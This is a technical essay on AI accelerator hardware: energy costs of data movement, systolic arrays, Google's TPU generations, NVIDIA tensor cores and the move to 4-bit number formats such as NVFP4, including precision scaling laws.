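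| GPU | Shape (M×N×K) | Multiply-accumulates | Inputs read | Multiply-accumulates per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 8×8×4 | 256 | 64 | 4 |
| A100 | 16×8×16 | 2,048 | 384 | 5 |
| H100 | 64×256×16 | 262,144 | 5,120 | 51 |

The V100's instruction is larger here than in Dally's account because software issues an 8×8×4 multiplication, while a single tensor core completes a 4×4×4 multiplication each clock cycle.

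NVIDIA also moved the tensor cores' matrices out of registers, the small memories beside the arithmetic units, over successive chips. On the V100, all three matrices had to be in registers, and data arriving from off-chip memory also passed through them. The A100 can copy data from off-chip memory straight into a larger on-chip memory, and the H100's tensor cores can read their inputs from there. Blackwell no longer keeps the matrices in registers. It gives each processing block 256 kilobytes of memory reserved for the tensor cores and lets two neighbouring blocks share inputs.

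### What it costs to move a number

Dally gives the energy for reading one 32-bit word from three kinds of memory:

| Memory | Energy per word (pJ) |
|---|---|
| Small on-chip memory (8 kilobytes) | 5 |
| Large on-chip memory (megabytes) | 50 |
| Off-chip memory | 640 |

Each step takes about ten times as much energy as the one before. The large on-chip memory is made of many small ones, so reading the word itself still takes 5 of the 50 picojoules. Sending the address across the chip and bringing the data back takes the other 45.

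The two 16-bit inputs of a multiply-accumulate fit into one word. Fetching that word from off-chip memory takes 640 picojoules and the arithmetic takes 1.5, so the chip has to use each number more than 400 times before the arithmetic takes more energy than the fetch.

Tenfold is only a rule of thumb. MIT's *DNN Accelerator Architectures* (2019) compares the energy used by each operation, measured on a 65-nanometre process. Reading a number from a unit's own registers takes the same energy as one arithmetic operation. Getting it from a neighbouring unit takes twice as much, reading it from a shared on-chip buffer takes 6 times as much, and fetching it from off-chip memory takes 200 times as much. Off-chip memory therefore uses more than thirty times the energy of the buffer. Passing numbers between neighbouring units saves energy because it uses only a third as much as going back to the buffer.

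### A systolic array, tick by tick

A systolic array is a grid of multiply-accumulate units, each of which passes numbers to its neighbours on every clock tick. *The Case for Asymmetric Systolic Array Floorplanning* (2023) describes the common layout, in which the chip first loads one weight into each unit. Inputs then move from left to right, while partial sums move down and leave at the bottom.

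For example, a grid of four units might hold the weights 1 and 2 in its top row and 3 and 4 in its bottom row. The chip multiplies two inputs, (5, 6) and (7, 8), by this matrix. The first number of each pair enters the top row, and the second enters the bottom row one tick later, so that it meets the sum coming down from the top row.

| Tick | Top left (weight 1) | Top right (weight 2) | Bottom left (weight 3) | Bottom right (weight 4) |
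|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5×1 = 5 | idle | idle | idle |
| 2 | 7×1 = 7 | 5×2 = 10 | 5 + 6×3 = **23** | idle |
| 3 | idle | 7×2 = 14 | 7 + 8×3 = **31** | 10 + 6×4 = **34** |
| 4 | idle | idle | idle | 14 + 8×4 = **46** |

The results are (23, 34) for the first input and (31, 46) for the second. The array did eight multiply-accumulates and read eight numbers from memory, four weights and four inputs. Separate units that fetched both numbers for every multiplication would have needed 16 reads and somewhere to store the partial sums. The advantage grows with the size of the array. In a 256 by 256 array, each input is read once and used in 256 multiplications. Half of the slots in the small example are idle, but a longer stream of inputs would fill most of them.

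This plan keeps the weights in place. A chip can instead keep the outputs in place, with each unit adding up one result as weights and inputs move past it. The top left unit would then compute 5×1, add 6×3 on the next tick and hold 23 until the end. *Low-Power Data Streaming in Systolic Arrays with Bus-Invert Coding* (2023) points out that sums then leave the array only once. But streaming in the weights along with the inputs doubles the memory bandwidth the array needs, according to *DiP* (2024).

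In *MAGNet*, Venkatesan, Shao and colleagues at NVIDIA compared the two dataflows on AlexNet, an image-recognition network. They simulated a processing element (a block of multiply-accumulate units with its own buffers) that used 8-bit weights and inputs and 24-bit sums.

| Share of the element's energy | Weights in place | Outputs in place |
|---|---|---|
| Weight buffer | 5% | 54% |
| Buffer for partial sums | 55% | 10% |
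| Input buffer | 11% | 7% |
| Arithmetic | 29% | 29% |

Each plan uses less energy on one kind of data and more on another. The arithmetic is the same in both plans and takes 29% of the energy in each, so their totals must be about equal.

Which plan is better depends on the shapes of the matrices. *Systolic Array Data Flows for Efficient Matrix Multiplication in Deep Neural Networks* (2024) simulated different shapes and found that the array used the least energy when it kept the smallest of the three matrices in place. When a language model answers only a few users at once, the weight matrix is by far the largest, so the TPU's plan of keeping weights in place works best with large batches.

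### Google's first TPU

In 2013, Google projected that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, its data centres would need twice the computing capacity. It set out to build a chip that would run trained networks at a tenth of the cost of GPUs. Jouppi, Young and colleagues (2017), in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*, report that the team designed, verified, built and deployed the chip in 15 months.

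The first TPU has a 256-by-256 systolic array of 8-bit multiply-accumulate units. At 700 million clock cycles a second, its 65,536 units do 92 trillion operations a second. The chip has about a dozen instructions, one of which can send a whole batch through the array. With a batch of 200, that instruction triggers 13 million multiply-accumulates, compared with 64 for a V100 tensor-core instruction in Dally's count. The TPU has no caches, branch prediction or similar features of general-purpose processors, and control logic takes up 2% of the die.

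Google compared the TPU with two chips it was using in 2015, an Intel Haswell CPU and NVIDIA's K80 GPU, on six of its own networks. Weighted by how often Google used each network, the TPU was 29 times as fast as the CPU and 15 times as fast as one of the K80's two dies. Its advantage over the GPU ranged from none on one network to 60x on another.

The paper's headline figure of 30 to 80 times as much work per watt excludes the power used by the server that hosts the chips. With the server included, the TPU did 17 to 34 times as much work per watt as the CPU and 14 to 16 times as much as the GPU.

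Manufacturing can't explain the TPU's advantage, since the TPU and K80 were both made on a 28-nanometre process and the CPU on a newer 22-nanometre one. The array can't explain all of it either, because the TPU used 8-bit integers, whereas the K80's fast arithmetic was in 32-bit floating point. Google also ran the K80 without its higher clock setting, to save power and cooling, and excluded NVIDIA's newer Maxwell GPUs because they lacked error correction in their internal memory. One application had to answer within 7 milliseconds, which limited the K80 to 37% of its maximum throughput, while the TPU, with its predictable timing, reached 80%.

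On average, the TPU performed only 21 trillion operations a second, out of a possible 92 trillion. Four of the six networks spent much of their time waiting for weights from off-chip memory, which supplied 34 billion bytes a second. Jouppi and colleagues tested possible improvements using a software model of the chip, accurate to about 8% on average. A 50% higher clock speed made almost no difference. A 512-by-512 array made the chip slightly slower, because real matrices fit badly into large tiles. For example, a 600-by-600 matrix takes nine steps on the TPU's 256-by-256 array and four on the larger one, but each of those four takes four times as long.

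Faster memory helped most. With the K80's type of memory, the TPU would have been about three times as fast in the same manufacturing process. The team says it might have built this version if it had taken more than 15 months. It also lacked the time to add support for sparsity and many power-saving features. Without those power-saving features, the chip used 88% of its full power at a tenth of the load. More design work in the same 15 months could therefore have improved the chip as much as a generation or two of better manufacturing. This makes the TPU one of the better examples of what automated researchers might add.

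### From TPU v2 to the chips of 2026

Google began building TPUs for training with TPU v2 in 2017. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) reviews five generations and stresses how little the architecture has changed. The block diagram of TPU v2 still describes Ironwood, the 2025 chip. Google made the parts larger, faster and more numerous. For 16-bit numbers, the arrays grew from 128 by 128 units to 256 by 256, which doubled the number of times each input is used per read. Ironwood can also work on 8-bit numbers.

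In 2026, Google split its TPU line into one chip for training and another for running models. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) gives the specifications of both. The last row of the table is the peak rate divided by the number of values the memory can supply each second.

| | First TPU | TPU v2 | Ironwood | TPU 8t | TPU 8i |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2015 | 2017 | 2025 | 2026 | 2026 |
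| Main use | Running models | Training | Training | Training | Running models |
| Peak trillion operations per second | 92 (8-bit) | 46 (16-bit) | 4,614 (8-bit) | 12,600 (4-bit) | 10,100 (4-bit) |
| Main on-chip memory (megabytes) | 28 | 32 | 128 | 128 | 384 |
| Off-chip bandwidth (billion bytes per second) | 34 | 700 | 7,300 | 6,528 | 8,601 |
| Operations per value read | 2,700 | 130 | 630 | 970 | 590 |

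TPU v2 relieved the first chip's shortage of memory bandwidth by adding stacks of high-bandwidth memory, but arithmetic speed has since outgrown bandwidth again. The training chip, TPU 8t, has slightly less bandwidth than Ironwood, while its peak arithmetic rate is 2.7 times as high. A factor of two comes from switching to 4-bit numbers, so the increase at a fixed format is about 1.4 times.

TPU 8i is designed to move less data. It has three times as much on-chip memory as Ironwood, so more of a model's working data for a long text can stay on the chip, where a read takes about a thirteenth of the energy of an off-chip read, by Dally's figures. A new unit combines partial results from different cores and cuts the delay of this step to a fifth. Google also rewired the network between chips, so that in a group of 1,024, data can reach any other chip in at most seven hops, down from 16.

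Gupta and Mugazambi claim up to twice the performance per watt of Ironwood for both chips. That is a vendor's best case, and the step to 4 bits could account for much of the gain. ServeTheHome's *Google's TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) describes the block diagram of TPU 8t as very similar to past designs, and mentions small savings in power and area that Google attributes to AI tools. Google has since added two more versions, TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max, and Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* notes that Google had never before introduced four TPU systems in one year. Adapting an existing design for different uses seems to be quicker than inventing a new one.

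Google claims in its review that TPUs have, over the longer term, got past the "Accelerator Wall". This is the pattern, described in a 2019 paper, in which most of an accelerator's gains after its first couple of generations come from better transistors. As evidence, Google stresses a 3,600-fold rise in the peak performance of a whole TPU supercomputer. But a factor of 36 came from connecting more chips, and the remaining factor of 100 per chip came partly from newer manufacturing, a second die, 3.4 times the power and a number format with half as many bits.

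Performance per watt is a better test. It rose 29-fold from TPU v2 to Ironwood, or about 15-fold without the step from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers. Dally credits manufacturing with only a 3x gain from 28 to 4 nanometres, and TPU v2 was already at 16. Even if manufacturing contributed twice his estimate, or 6x, Google's designers must have contributed roughly 2.5x or more in eight years without changing the basic architecture. The review doesn't explain where the gain came from, and it uses rated power and peak speed, so the figure for real workloads could be quite different.

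### MAGNet and the search for better dataflows

Software can search for a good dataflow automatically. MAGNet, which Venkatesan and colleagues at NVIDIA published in 2019, takes a set of neural networks, limits such as chip area, and a goal such as low energy. It produces the logic description of an accelerator and a plan for running the networks on it. An optimiser uses earlier results to pick each new design to try, and standard design software estimates the design's speed, area and power, so the search doesn't require manufacturing any chips.

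The researchers used MAGNet to test mixed dataflows that keep both weights and sums close to the arithmetic units. In one of them, a unit adds several products into the same sum before writing it back to the buffer, while a small store beside the unit holds a few weights for reuse. In simulations for a 16-nanometre process, the best 8-bit design for ResNet-50 was 1.75 times as energy-efficient as one modelled on NVIDIA's earlier open-source accelerator and did 2.1 times as much work per unit of area.

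NVIDIA later used MAGNet to design a 5-nanometre test chip, and Dally gives its efficiency as about 100 trillion operations per second per watt. *A 95.6-TOPS/W Deep Learning Inference Accelerator* (Keller, Venkatesan and colleagues, 2023) reports 95.6 for a benchmark layer in which half of the 4-bit inputs were zeros, with the chip at 0.46 volts, the lowest voltage at which it runs. The lowest voltage usually goes with the lowest clock speed, in which case the chip was running at less than a tenth of its top speed. Its efficiency on the language model BERT, at its normal voltage, was 38.7.

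That is still about four times the B200's peak of 10 trillion operations per second per watt for dense 4-bit numbers. The comparison favours the test chip, a 0.153-square-millimetre piece of silicon, because the B200's 1,000 watts also power its off-chip memory and its links to other GPUs. MAGNet mainly automates the design of the arithmetic core, which Dally says is the easy part of an accelerator. He says most of the work goes into the memory system and the on-chip network around it.

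NVIDIA still treats such chips as a preview of its products. In the slides for *Deep Learning Hardware*, Dally (2022) predicts that whatever works in an accelerator will end up in the GPU. One of these research accelerators gives an idea of how much the GPU could gain. It spends 47% of its energy on arithmetic and 53% on buffers and data movement. Eliminating that 53% would make the accelerator 2.1 times as efficient, but no real chip can do that. The slides also list a circuit that sends data along on-chip wires with a quarter of the usual energy. If it cut the entire 53% to a quarter of its current level, the accelerator would be 1.7 times as efficient. Further gains would require arithmetic that uses less energy, and the most direct way to achieve that is to use shorter numbers.

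## Number formats from 32 bits to 4 and below

Between 2012 and 2024, NVIDIA's GPUs went from 32-bit to 4-bit arithmetic, which cut the energy of multiplying numbers even more than the energy of moving them. In published comparisons, models trained mostly in 4 bits perform almost as well as those trained in 8 or 16. Going below 4 bits can still save a good deal of memory traffic, but the case that it would speed up training is weak.

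### Why multiplication gets cheaper faster than traffic

A multiplier works like long multiplication on paper. To multiply 1011 by 1101 (11 by 13), it multiplies each of the four bits of one number by each of the four bits of the other, which gives 16 one-bit products. It adds these in four shifted rows, worth 11, 0, 44 and 88, to get 143. Two 8-bit numbers give 64 one-bit products and two 2-bit numbers give 4, so the work grows with the square of the number of bits.

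The energy needed to move a number falls only in proportion to its length, because a wire uses the same energy for every bit. Dally's figure for reading a 32-bit word from off-chip memory is 640 picojoules, or 20 per bit. At that rate, reading a number in NVFP4, which takes up 4.5 bits including its share of the scale, takes 90 picojoules, about a seventh as much. By the square rule, multiplying 4-bit numbers takes a sixty-fourth of the energy of multiplying 32-bit ones.

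To multiply two floating-point numbers, a chip multiplies their fractions and adds their exponents. It first restores the leading 1 that the format leaves out of each fraction, so FP16, with 10 fraction bits, needs an 11-bit multiplier and 11 × 11 = 121 one-bit products.

| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | One-bit products | Largest value | First NVIDIA tensor cores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
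| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 576 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | none |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 121 | 65,504 | 2017 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 64 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 2020 |
| INT8 | none | none | 64 | 127 | 2018 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 5 | 2 | 9 | 57,344 | 2022 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 3 | 16 | 448 | 2022 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 2 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 2024 |

The whole arithmetic unit shrinks more slowly. Tensor cores add up the products in 32 bits however short the inputs are, and the chip still has to deliver the inputs. This is why halving the input length only doubles the peak rate on chips such as NVIDIA's GB200. The newer GB300 does better in the last step, running 4-bit arithmetic at three times its 8-bit rate, according to *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*.

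### From FP32 to 8 bits

Moving from 32 to 16 bits was easy for running models and a little harder for training them. Training computes gradients, which say how much each weight should change. Many gradients are too small for FP16's five exponent bits and become zero unless engineers scale them up. BF16 avoids this problem by keeping FP32's eight exponent bits and giving up fraction bits. This makes it less precise than FP16, but small errors harm neural networks less than lost gradients do.

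At 8 bits, designers have to choose between range and precision. E5M2 covers a wide range but has only four steps per doubling, while E4M3 has eight steps per doubling but a maximum of 448. INT8 spaces its values evenly, which suits running a trained model whose range of values engineers can measure in advance, but gives large relative errors for small numbers. In his *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* talk, Dally pointed out that an integer format has to store 1.5 as 1 or 2, an error of a third, and most values in a neural network are small.

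Training in 8 bits already relies on scale factors. The 8-bit model that NVIDIA used as its reference for NVFP4 has one scale for each 128-by-128 block of weights and one for every 128 inputs or gradients. At 4 bits the blocks have to be much smaller.

### How NVFP4 stores a block

In NVFP4, sixteen E2M1 values (0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with either sign) share one scale stored in E4M3. Because E4M3 itself has a limited range, NVFP4 also gives the entire matrix one 32-bit scale, which takes up almost no space.

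To convert a matrix, the chip looks for its largest absolute value and divides it by 6 × 448, the largest 4-bit value times the largest scale. Suppose the largest value is 2.688, which gives a matrix scale of 0.001. Within each block, the chip then divides the largest absolute value by 6. If that value is 0.1, the ideal block scale is 0.01667, or 16.67 in units of the matrix scale. E4M3 can hold 16 or 18 but nothing in between, so the chip stores 16, and the actual scale is 0.016. Finally, it divides every number by 0.016 and rounds to the nearest 4-bit value. Eight of the sixteen numbers are enough to show the result:

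| Original | Divided by 0.016 | 4-bit value | Result in NVFP4 | Result in MXFP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.100 | 6.25 | 6 | 0.096 | 0.094 |
| −0.076 | −4.75 | −4 | −0.064 | −0.063 |
| 0.055 | 3.44 | 3 | 0.048 | 0.063 |
| 0.030 | 1.88 | 2 | 0.032 | 0.031 |
| 0.021 | 1.31 | 1.5 | 0.024 | 0.016 |
| −0.013 | −0.81 | −1 | −0.016 | −0.016 |
| 0.007 | 0.44 | 0.5 | 0.008 | 0 |
| 0.003 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

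The last column uses MXFP4, an industry standard with the same 4-bit values. Its blocks have 32 numbers, which brings storage down to 4.25 bits per number, but its scales can only be powers of two. The ideal scale of 0.01667 lies between 1/64 and 1/32. NVIDIA rounds up to avoid cutting off large values, so the scale becomes 1/32, nearly twice the ideal. The largest number then rounds to 3, and the values 4 and 6 go unused in this block. The average squared error is about 1.5 times that of NVFP4.

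### Clipping outliers

A scale large enough for the largest number makes the steps coarse for all the others. Clipping uses a smaller scale and cuts off the outliers, which increases the error on a few numbers and reduces it on the rest. In Dally's example, a layer's weights range from −0.8 to 0.8, but most lie within 0.2 of zero.

If a 4-bit integer format with levels from −7 to 7 has to represent weights up to 0.8, its steps are 0.114 wide, and rounding gives an average squared error of about 0.0011 (the step squared, divided by 12). Clipping at 0.2 reduces the steps to 0.029 and the rounding error to about 0.00007, but a weight of 0.8 then becomes 0.2, a squared error of 0.36. Clipping therefore reduces the total error only if there are more than about 350 weights within ±0.2 for each outlier of 0.8.

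Dally said that the best choice of clipping makes 4 bits almost as good as 6, and that scaling small groups separately is worth roughly one more bit. He took these gains from charts of rounding error, which don't measure how well a trained model performs. He also credited clipping with making NVFP4 work, but NVIDIA's published training recipe doesn't deliberately clip. It maps the largest number in each block to the value 6. That makes sense for blocks of 16, because an outlier can reduce the precision of at most 15 other numbers.

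### What it takes to train in 4 bits

Training requires three matrix products for each linear layer. The forward pass multiplies the inputs by the weights, and the backward pass uses two more products to compute the gradients for the inputs and the weights. In its 12-billion-parameter test, NVIDIA ran all three in NVFP4 for most linear layers. It kept attention, the embeddings and the normalisation layers in 16 or 32 bits, and stored a 32-bit master copy of the weights.

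Rounding to the nearest value can erase small gradients. A gradient that comes to 0.1 after scaling always rounds to zero, so it never affects the weight. Stochastic rounding turns it into 0.5 one time in five and into 0 otherwise, which averages 0.1. NVIDIA found stochastic rounding essential for gradients but harmful elsewhere. A 1.2-billion-parameter model diverged when the researchers rounded its weights or activations (the values passed between layers) this way.

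To deal with outliers, the recipe applies a Hadamard transform, which replaces a group of numbers with their sums and differences. For example, it turns (8, 0, 0, 0) into (4, 4, 4, 4), which a shared scale can represent exactly. The other input to the matrix product gets a matching transform, so the two transforms cancel out. NVIDIA also scales weights in 16-by-16 squares, because the backward pass reads the weight matrix along the other dimension and would otherwise use weights rounded differently from those in the forward pass.

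NVIDIA eliminated the 4-bit model's remaining 1.5% gap in loss (the error in predicting the next token) by switching to BF16 for the last 18% of the run. Switching only the forward pass left a 0.5% gap but used higher precision for just 6% of the total computation.

Closing a loss gap of 1.5% can take many more training tokens. When NVIDIA trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, the final loss was about 1.5% higher with NVFP4 than with BF16, and about 2.5% higher with MXFP4. MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens to match NVFP4. If every percentage point required a similar increase, closing NVFP4's gap with BF16 would take more than 50% extra tokens and could cancel most of the speed gain. This is only a rough estimate, and scores on most tests hardly changed, but it explains why researchers are working so hard to reduce the gap by fractions of a percent.

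Newer recipes have somewhat narrowed the gap in loss between NVFP4 and BF16 training. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, by researchers at NVIDIA and the Institute of Science and Technology Austria, combines techniques from several recipes into one called Mosaic. After a trillion tokens, its loss was within 1.2% of BF16 for an 8-billion-parameter model, and within 0.81% for a 30-billion-parameter model that uses about 3 billion parameters per token. These gaps are 0.24 and 0.36 percentage points smaller than with NVIDIA's 2025 recipe, and the reductions are several times larger than the variation between repeated runs. Most of the differences in test scores were too small to distinguish from noise. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding a correction for outliers narrowed the loss gap by a similar amount, from 0.94% to 0.59%.

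The Mosaic recipe still failed without some high-precision layers. With every linear layer in 4 bits, the 8-billion-parameter model diverged after more than 300 billion tokens, although a close variant of the recipe had worked on small models over shorter runs. The failure may depend on the architecture. *Dory1.0-4B* reports training a model with an unusual, looped architecture for about 4.5 trillion tokens without exempting its first or last layers from 4 bits. The run then switched to BF16 to finish, as NVIDIA recommends for closing the gap.

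### Measured speed gains

NVIDIA's 12-billion-parameter study measured accuracy, not speed. The best evidence on speed for a large model comes from the MLPerf benchmark, in which chipmakers trained the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. NVIDIA reports that switching from FP8 to NVFP4 between two rounds of the benchmark made the same GB200 systems up to 1.4 times as fast. The switch doubles the peak rate, so a 1.4x gain means the faster arithmetic affected about 57% of the original running time, if nothing else changed. NVIDIA also improved its software between the rounds, so the gain from the format alone was probably smaller.

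The gains over BF16 vary widely. Dory1.0-4B gained about 20%, while *Quartet II* (2026) reports 85% for a 1.1-billion-parameter model on a single RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card. After that speedup, about 60% of the running time went on operations that the 4-bit recipe doesn't change. The matrix products must therefore have become about three times as fast, and making them infinitely fast would raise the total speed by only another two-thirds. The researchers expect the 60% share to shrink in larger models, where matrix products take more of the time.

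### Scaling laws for precision

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, asked how many bits are best for a given training budget. They trained 465 small language models, with 30 to 220 million parameters, at precisions from 3 to 16 bits. In their law, low precision has the same effect as removing parameters:

L = A × N_eff^(−α) + B × D^(−β) + E, where N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))³.

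L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and P the number of bits. The other letters are fitted constants. The cube comes from applying the same penalty to the weights, the activations and the stored values used by attention. Kumar and colleagues assume that compute is proportional to N × D × P, so an 8-bit model can have twice as many parameters as a 16-bit one for the same compute.

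At the best P, 1% more bits gives 1% more effective parameters. With x = P/γ, this happens when 3x = e^x − 1, so x ≈ 1.9. The researchers put the best precision at 7 to 8 bits, which implies a γ of about 3.9. That γ also roughly reproduces their warning that training below 4 bits would require models more than four times as large.

| Bits | Effective share of the parameters | Effective parameters per unit of compute (16 bits = 1) |
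|---|---|---|
| 16 | 95% | 1.0 |
| 8 | 66% | 1.4 |
| 4 | 26% | 1.1 |
| 3 | 15% | 0.9 |
| 2 | 6% | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1% | 0.2 |

This law implies that the move to 8 bits was worthwhile, that 4 bits is slightly better than 16 but worse than 8, and that going below 4 makes things worse. But the researchers fitted it to integer formats and rounded numbers only in the forward pass. They checked it on models of up to 1.7 billion parameters and found that floating-point formats did somewhat better than predicted, especially at 4 bits. They call their findings suggestive rather than prescriptive.

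The optimal number of bits depends on how numbers are rounded. Since the best P is 1.9 times γ, any technique that lowers γ lowers the best number of bits by the same proportion. If block scaling and clipping make 4 bits as good as 6, the optimum would fall from about 7.5 bits to 5. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) found that Kumar's law fits floating-point training poorly, and proposed one that accounts for exponent bits, fraction bits and block size. According to this law, more training data eventually makes a low-precision model worse, but smaller blocks let it train on more data before that happens.

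Kumar and colleagues found that the best precision doesn't depend on the compute budget as long as model size is free to vary. Two papers from 2026 disagree about larger training runs, or at least stress different things. *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining* (2026) predicts that the best precision rises with the budget, because part of the rounding error remains while the other sources of loss shrink. *Where, When, and How Many Bits?* (2026), a mathematical analysis of a simplified training process, concludes that low precision need not set a floor on the error if models get wider and train for longer, though the error falls more slowly with compute. Under either account, short formats look less attractive for the largest training runs, where companies would most like to save money.

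*Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining* also recommends using low precision first in the backward pass, because it accounts for two-thirds of the computation. This agrees with NVIDIA's finding that most of the loss gap came from the forward pass.

### Running models with fewer than 4 bits

Companies can also train a model in 16 bits and shorten the weights afterwards. *CAT-Q* (2026) summarises how well this works. It is generally effective at 8 bits, some methods also do well at 4, and results at 2 bits are poor. Kumar and colleagues fitted the damage as

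δ = C × (D^a / N^b) × e^(−P/c),

where a, b, c and C are positive constants. Each bit removed multiplies the damage by the same factor, and the damage increases with the amount of training data. Their explanation is that a model packs more information into its weights the longer it trains, so disturbing them does more harm. This is bad news for modern models, which often train on far more data than would be best for training cost alone. Llama 3 8B, for instance, saw about 2,000 tokens per parameter, when roughly 20 would have made the best use of the training budget.

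Training with short weights in mind works better. Ternary models restrict every weight to −1, 0 or 1, which takes 1.58 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 3). Multiplying by such a weight means keeping the other number, dropping it or flipping its sign, so the chip needs no multiplier. *Litespark Inference For CPUs* (2026) claims that models trained this way can match full-precision ones. But even the most recent method in CAT-Q's comparison needs 10 billion tokens of retraining to convert an existing model. According to the literature review in *Baseline Shape Decides the Verdict* (2026), one study of models with up to 8 billion parameters found that models with 2 bits or fewer need more training tokens. The best results in that study came from spending about 90% of the training budget in full precision before switching to short weights. This schedule saves energy when the model runs, but hardly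 any during training.

### Lookup tables and logarithms

NVIDIA's Rubin GPUs, the generation after Blackwell, have a mode for 3-bit weights. Each weight is stored as an index from 0 to 7 into a table of eight 8-bit numbers (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026, *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?*). Each block of 512 weights shares one 64-bit table, which adds 0.125 bits per weight, so the total is 3.125 bits per weight.

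The table entries can be any values the 8-bit format allows. If the weights in a block form two clusters, most of the entries can be placed within those clusters. NVFP4 has more values but fixes their spacing, although it adjusts its scale every 16 numbers instead of every 512. Their relative accuracy will depend on the model and on how well software chooses the tables.

The tensor core looks up each weight and then multiplies in FP8, so this mode saves memory traffic but no arithmetic. It reads 1.44 times less weight data than NVFP4. The weights of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, would take up 1,094 gigabytes instead of 1,575 and fit on four Rubin GPUs instead of six.

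The lookup mode can also slow a model down. Suppose that with NVFP4, arithmetic and weight traffic take equally long at a batch of 1,000 tokens, and that FP8 arithmetic runs at half the speed of 4-bit arithmetic. The lookup mode then gives its full 1.44x gain up to a batch of about 350 tokens, is no faster than NVFP4 at 500, and takes twice as long at 1,000. It suits quick answers to a few users, where memory is the bottleneck, but not large batches.

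Logarithmic formats would save arithmetic instead. They store only an exponent, which can be a fraction, as in 2^(3/8), so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. They are also slightly more accurate. With four steps per doubling, neighbouring values are always 19% apart and the worst error is about 9%, compared with gaps of up to 25% and a worst error of about 13% for a floating-point format with the same number of steps.

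Addition is the difficult part, because the chip has to convert logarithms back into ordinary numbers first. Dally described a method that needs fewer conversions, in which the chip sorts the products into, say, eight groups by the fractional part of the exponent, adds up each group with simple shifts, and converts only the eight totals. He admitted that logarithmic formats haven't been a great commercial success, because floating point is almost as good and more familiar.

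Edwards (2018), in *AI is all about low-energy hardware says Dally*, reports that Dally called exponential coding, a similar idea, his best approach so far. He put its energy at 10 femtojoules per operation on a 16-nanometre process and said moving the data would then become the problem. At the time, many designers of chips for small devices already thought 1-bit weights were enough for many applications. Eight years later, the shortest format that NVIDIA's data-centre tensor cores compute in is still 4-bit floating point.

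### How many doublings are left

Asked in Singapore what would follow NVFP4, Dally said that formats could go well below 4 bits and that there was room for "a bunch of doublings", although the easy ones were gone. Del Sozzo and colleagues consider it implausible that bit widths can keep shrinking as they have. The largest possible gains over a 4-bit format are easy to work out:

| Bits | Traffic, including half a bit for scales | Multiplier energy, only the weights shortened | Multiplier energy, both inputs shortened | Energy of the whole chip |
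|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.3x | 1.3x | 1.8x | 1.5x |
| 2 | 1.8x | 2x | 4x | 2.6x |
| 1 | 3x | 4x | 16x | 6.2x |

The last column assumes that a 4-bit chip uses 47% of its energy for arithmetic and 53% for moving data, like NVIDIA's research accelerator. It also assumes that the energy for arithmetic falls with the square of the number of bits, and the energy for moving data in proportion to it. This overstates the savings, because a 4-bit floating-point multiplier has only four one-bit products and the adders behind it don't get smaller. Most ternary models also keep their activations at higher precision, so the column for shortened weights is more realistic for them.

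Even under these assumptions, going to 1 bit would give between two and three doublings in energy efficiency. Dally argued that formats could go below 1 bit, because arithmetic coding, a compression method, can store a symbol in less than one bit. This works when some symbols are much more common than others. If 90% of the weights were zero and the rest all had the same value, each would take 0.47 bits on average. But the chip has to decompress the weights before it multiplies, so here too the saving is in traffic.

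For training, the loss of accuracy could easily outweigh the gain. If the compute required fell with the square of the number of bits, Kumar's law would put the best precision at 3 bits, but 3 bits would beat 4 by only about 4%, and 2 bits would be slightly worse than 4. Dally's doublings therefore depend on finding another improvement in rounding like block scaling, rather than on removing more bits from the present formats. He said he couldn't discuss some formats because they will appear in future GPUs, so he may know of one. On the published evidence, Del Sozzo and colleagues are closer to the truth about training. For running models, cutting weight traffic by another factor of 1.5 to 2 seems realistic, given that Rubin already offers 1.44x.

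### Testing and adopting a new format

Automated researchers could easily propose new formats and training recipes. *Elucidating the Design Space of FP4 training* (Hu, Luschi and Balanca, 2025), from the chip company Graphcore, evaluated thousands of combinations of rounding, scaling and other techniques. It found that an 8-bit scale with five exponent bits and three fraction bits could be a good compromise between range and precision. Rubin's tensor cores accept such a scale, unlike Blackwell's, but it is unclear whether NVIDIA took the idea from this work.

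It is hard to tell which proposals will work at full size. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* found that the ranking of the recipes didn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and that weaker recipes often looked better at first. It concludes that short trials can reveal severe instability but can't show whether a recipe will preserve accuracy in a long run.

A large company can run longer trials. By the six-operations rule, training the 30-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens takes at least half a day on a thousand H100s running at 40% of their peak, and the 8-billion-parameter model takes about a day and a half. Both are much quicker than a wafer run, and a company with enough chips can run many such trials in parallel. Automated researchers working on 4-bit training would therefore be limited mainly by how many GPUs they were allowed to use. The final test at the scale of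 a leading model would still take weeks or months, however quickly they worked.

New formats have also been slow to spread. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) examined 837 notable AI models released since 2008 and identified the training format of 272. FP16 and BF16 were each used in half of new models after about three years and became the default within five. Epoch projected that FP8 could become standard around 2028, six years after the H100 introduced it, and that 4-bit training might follow.

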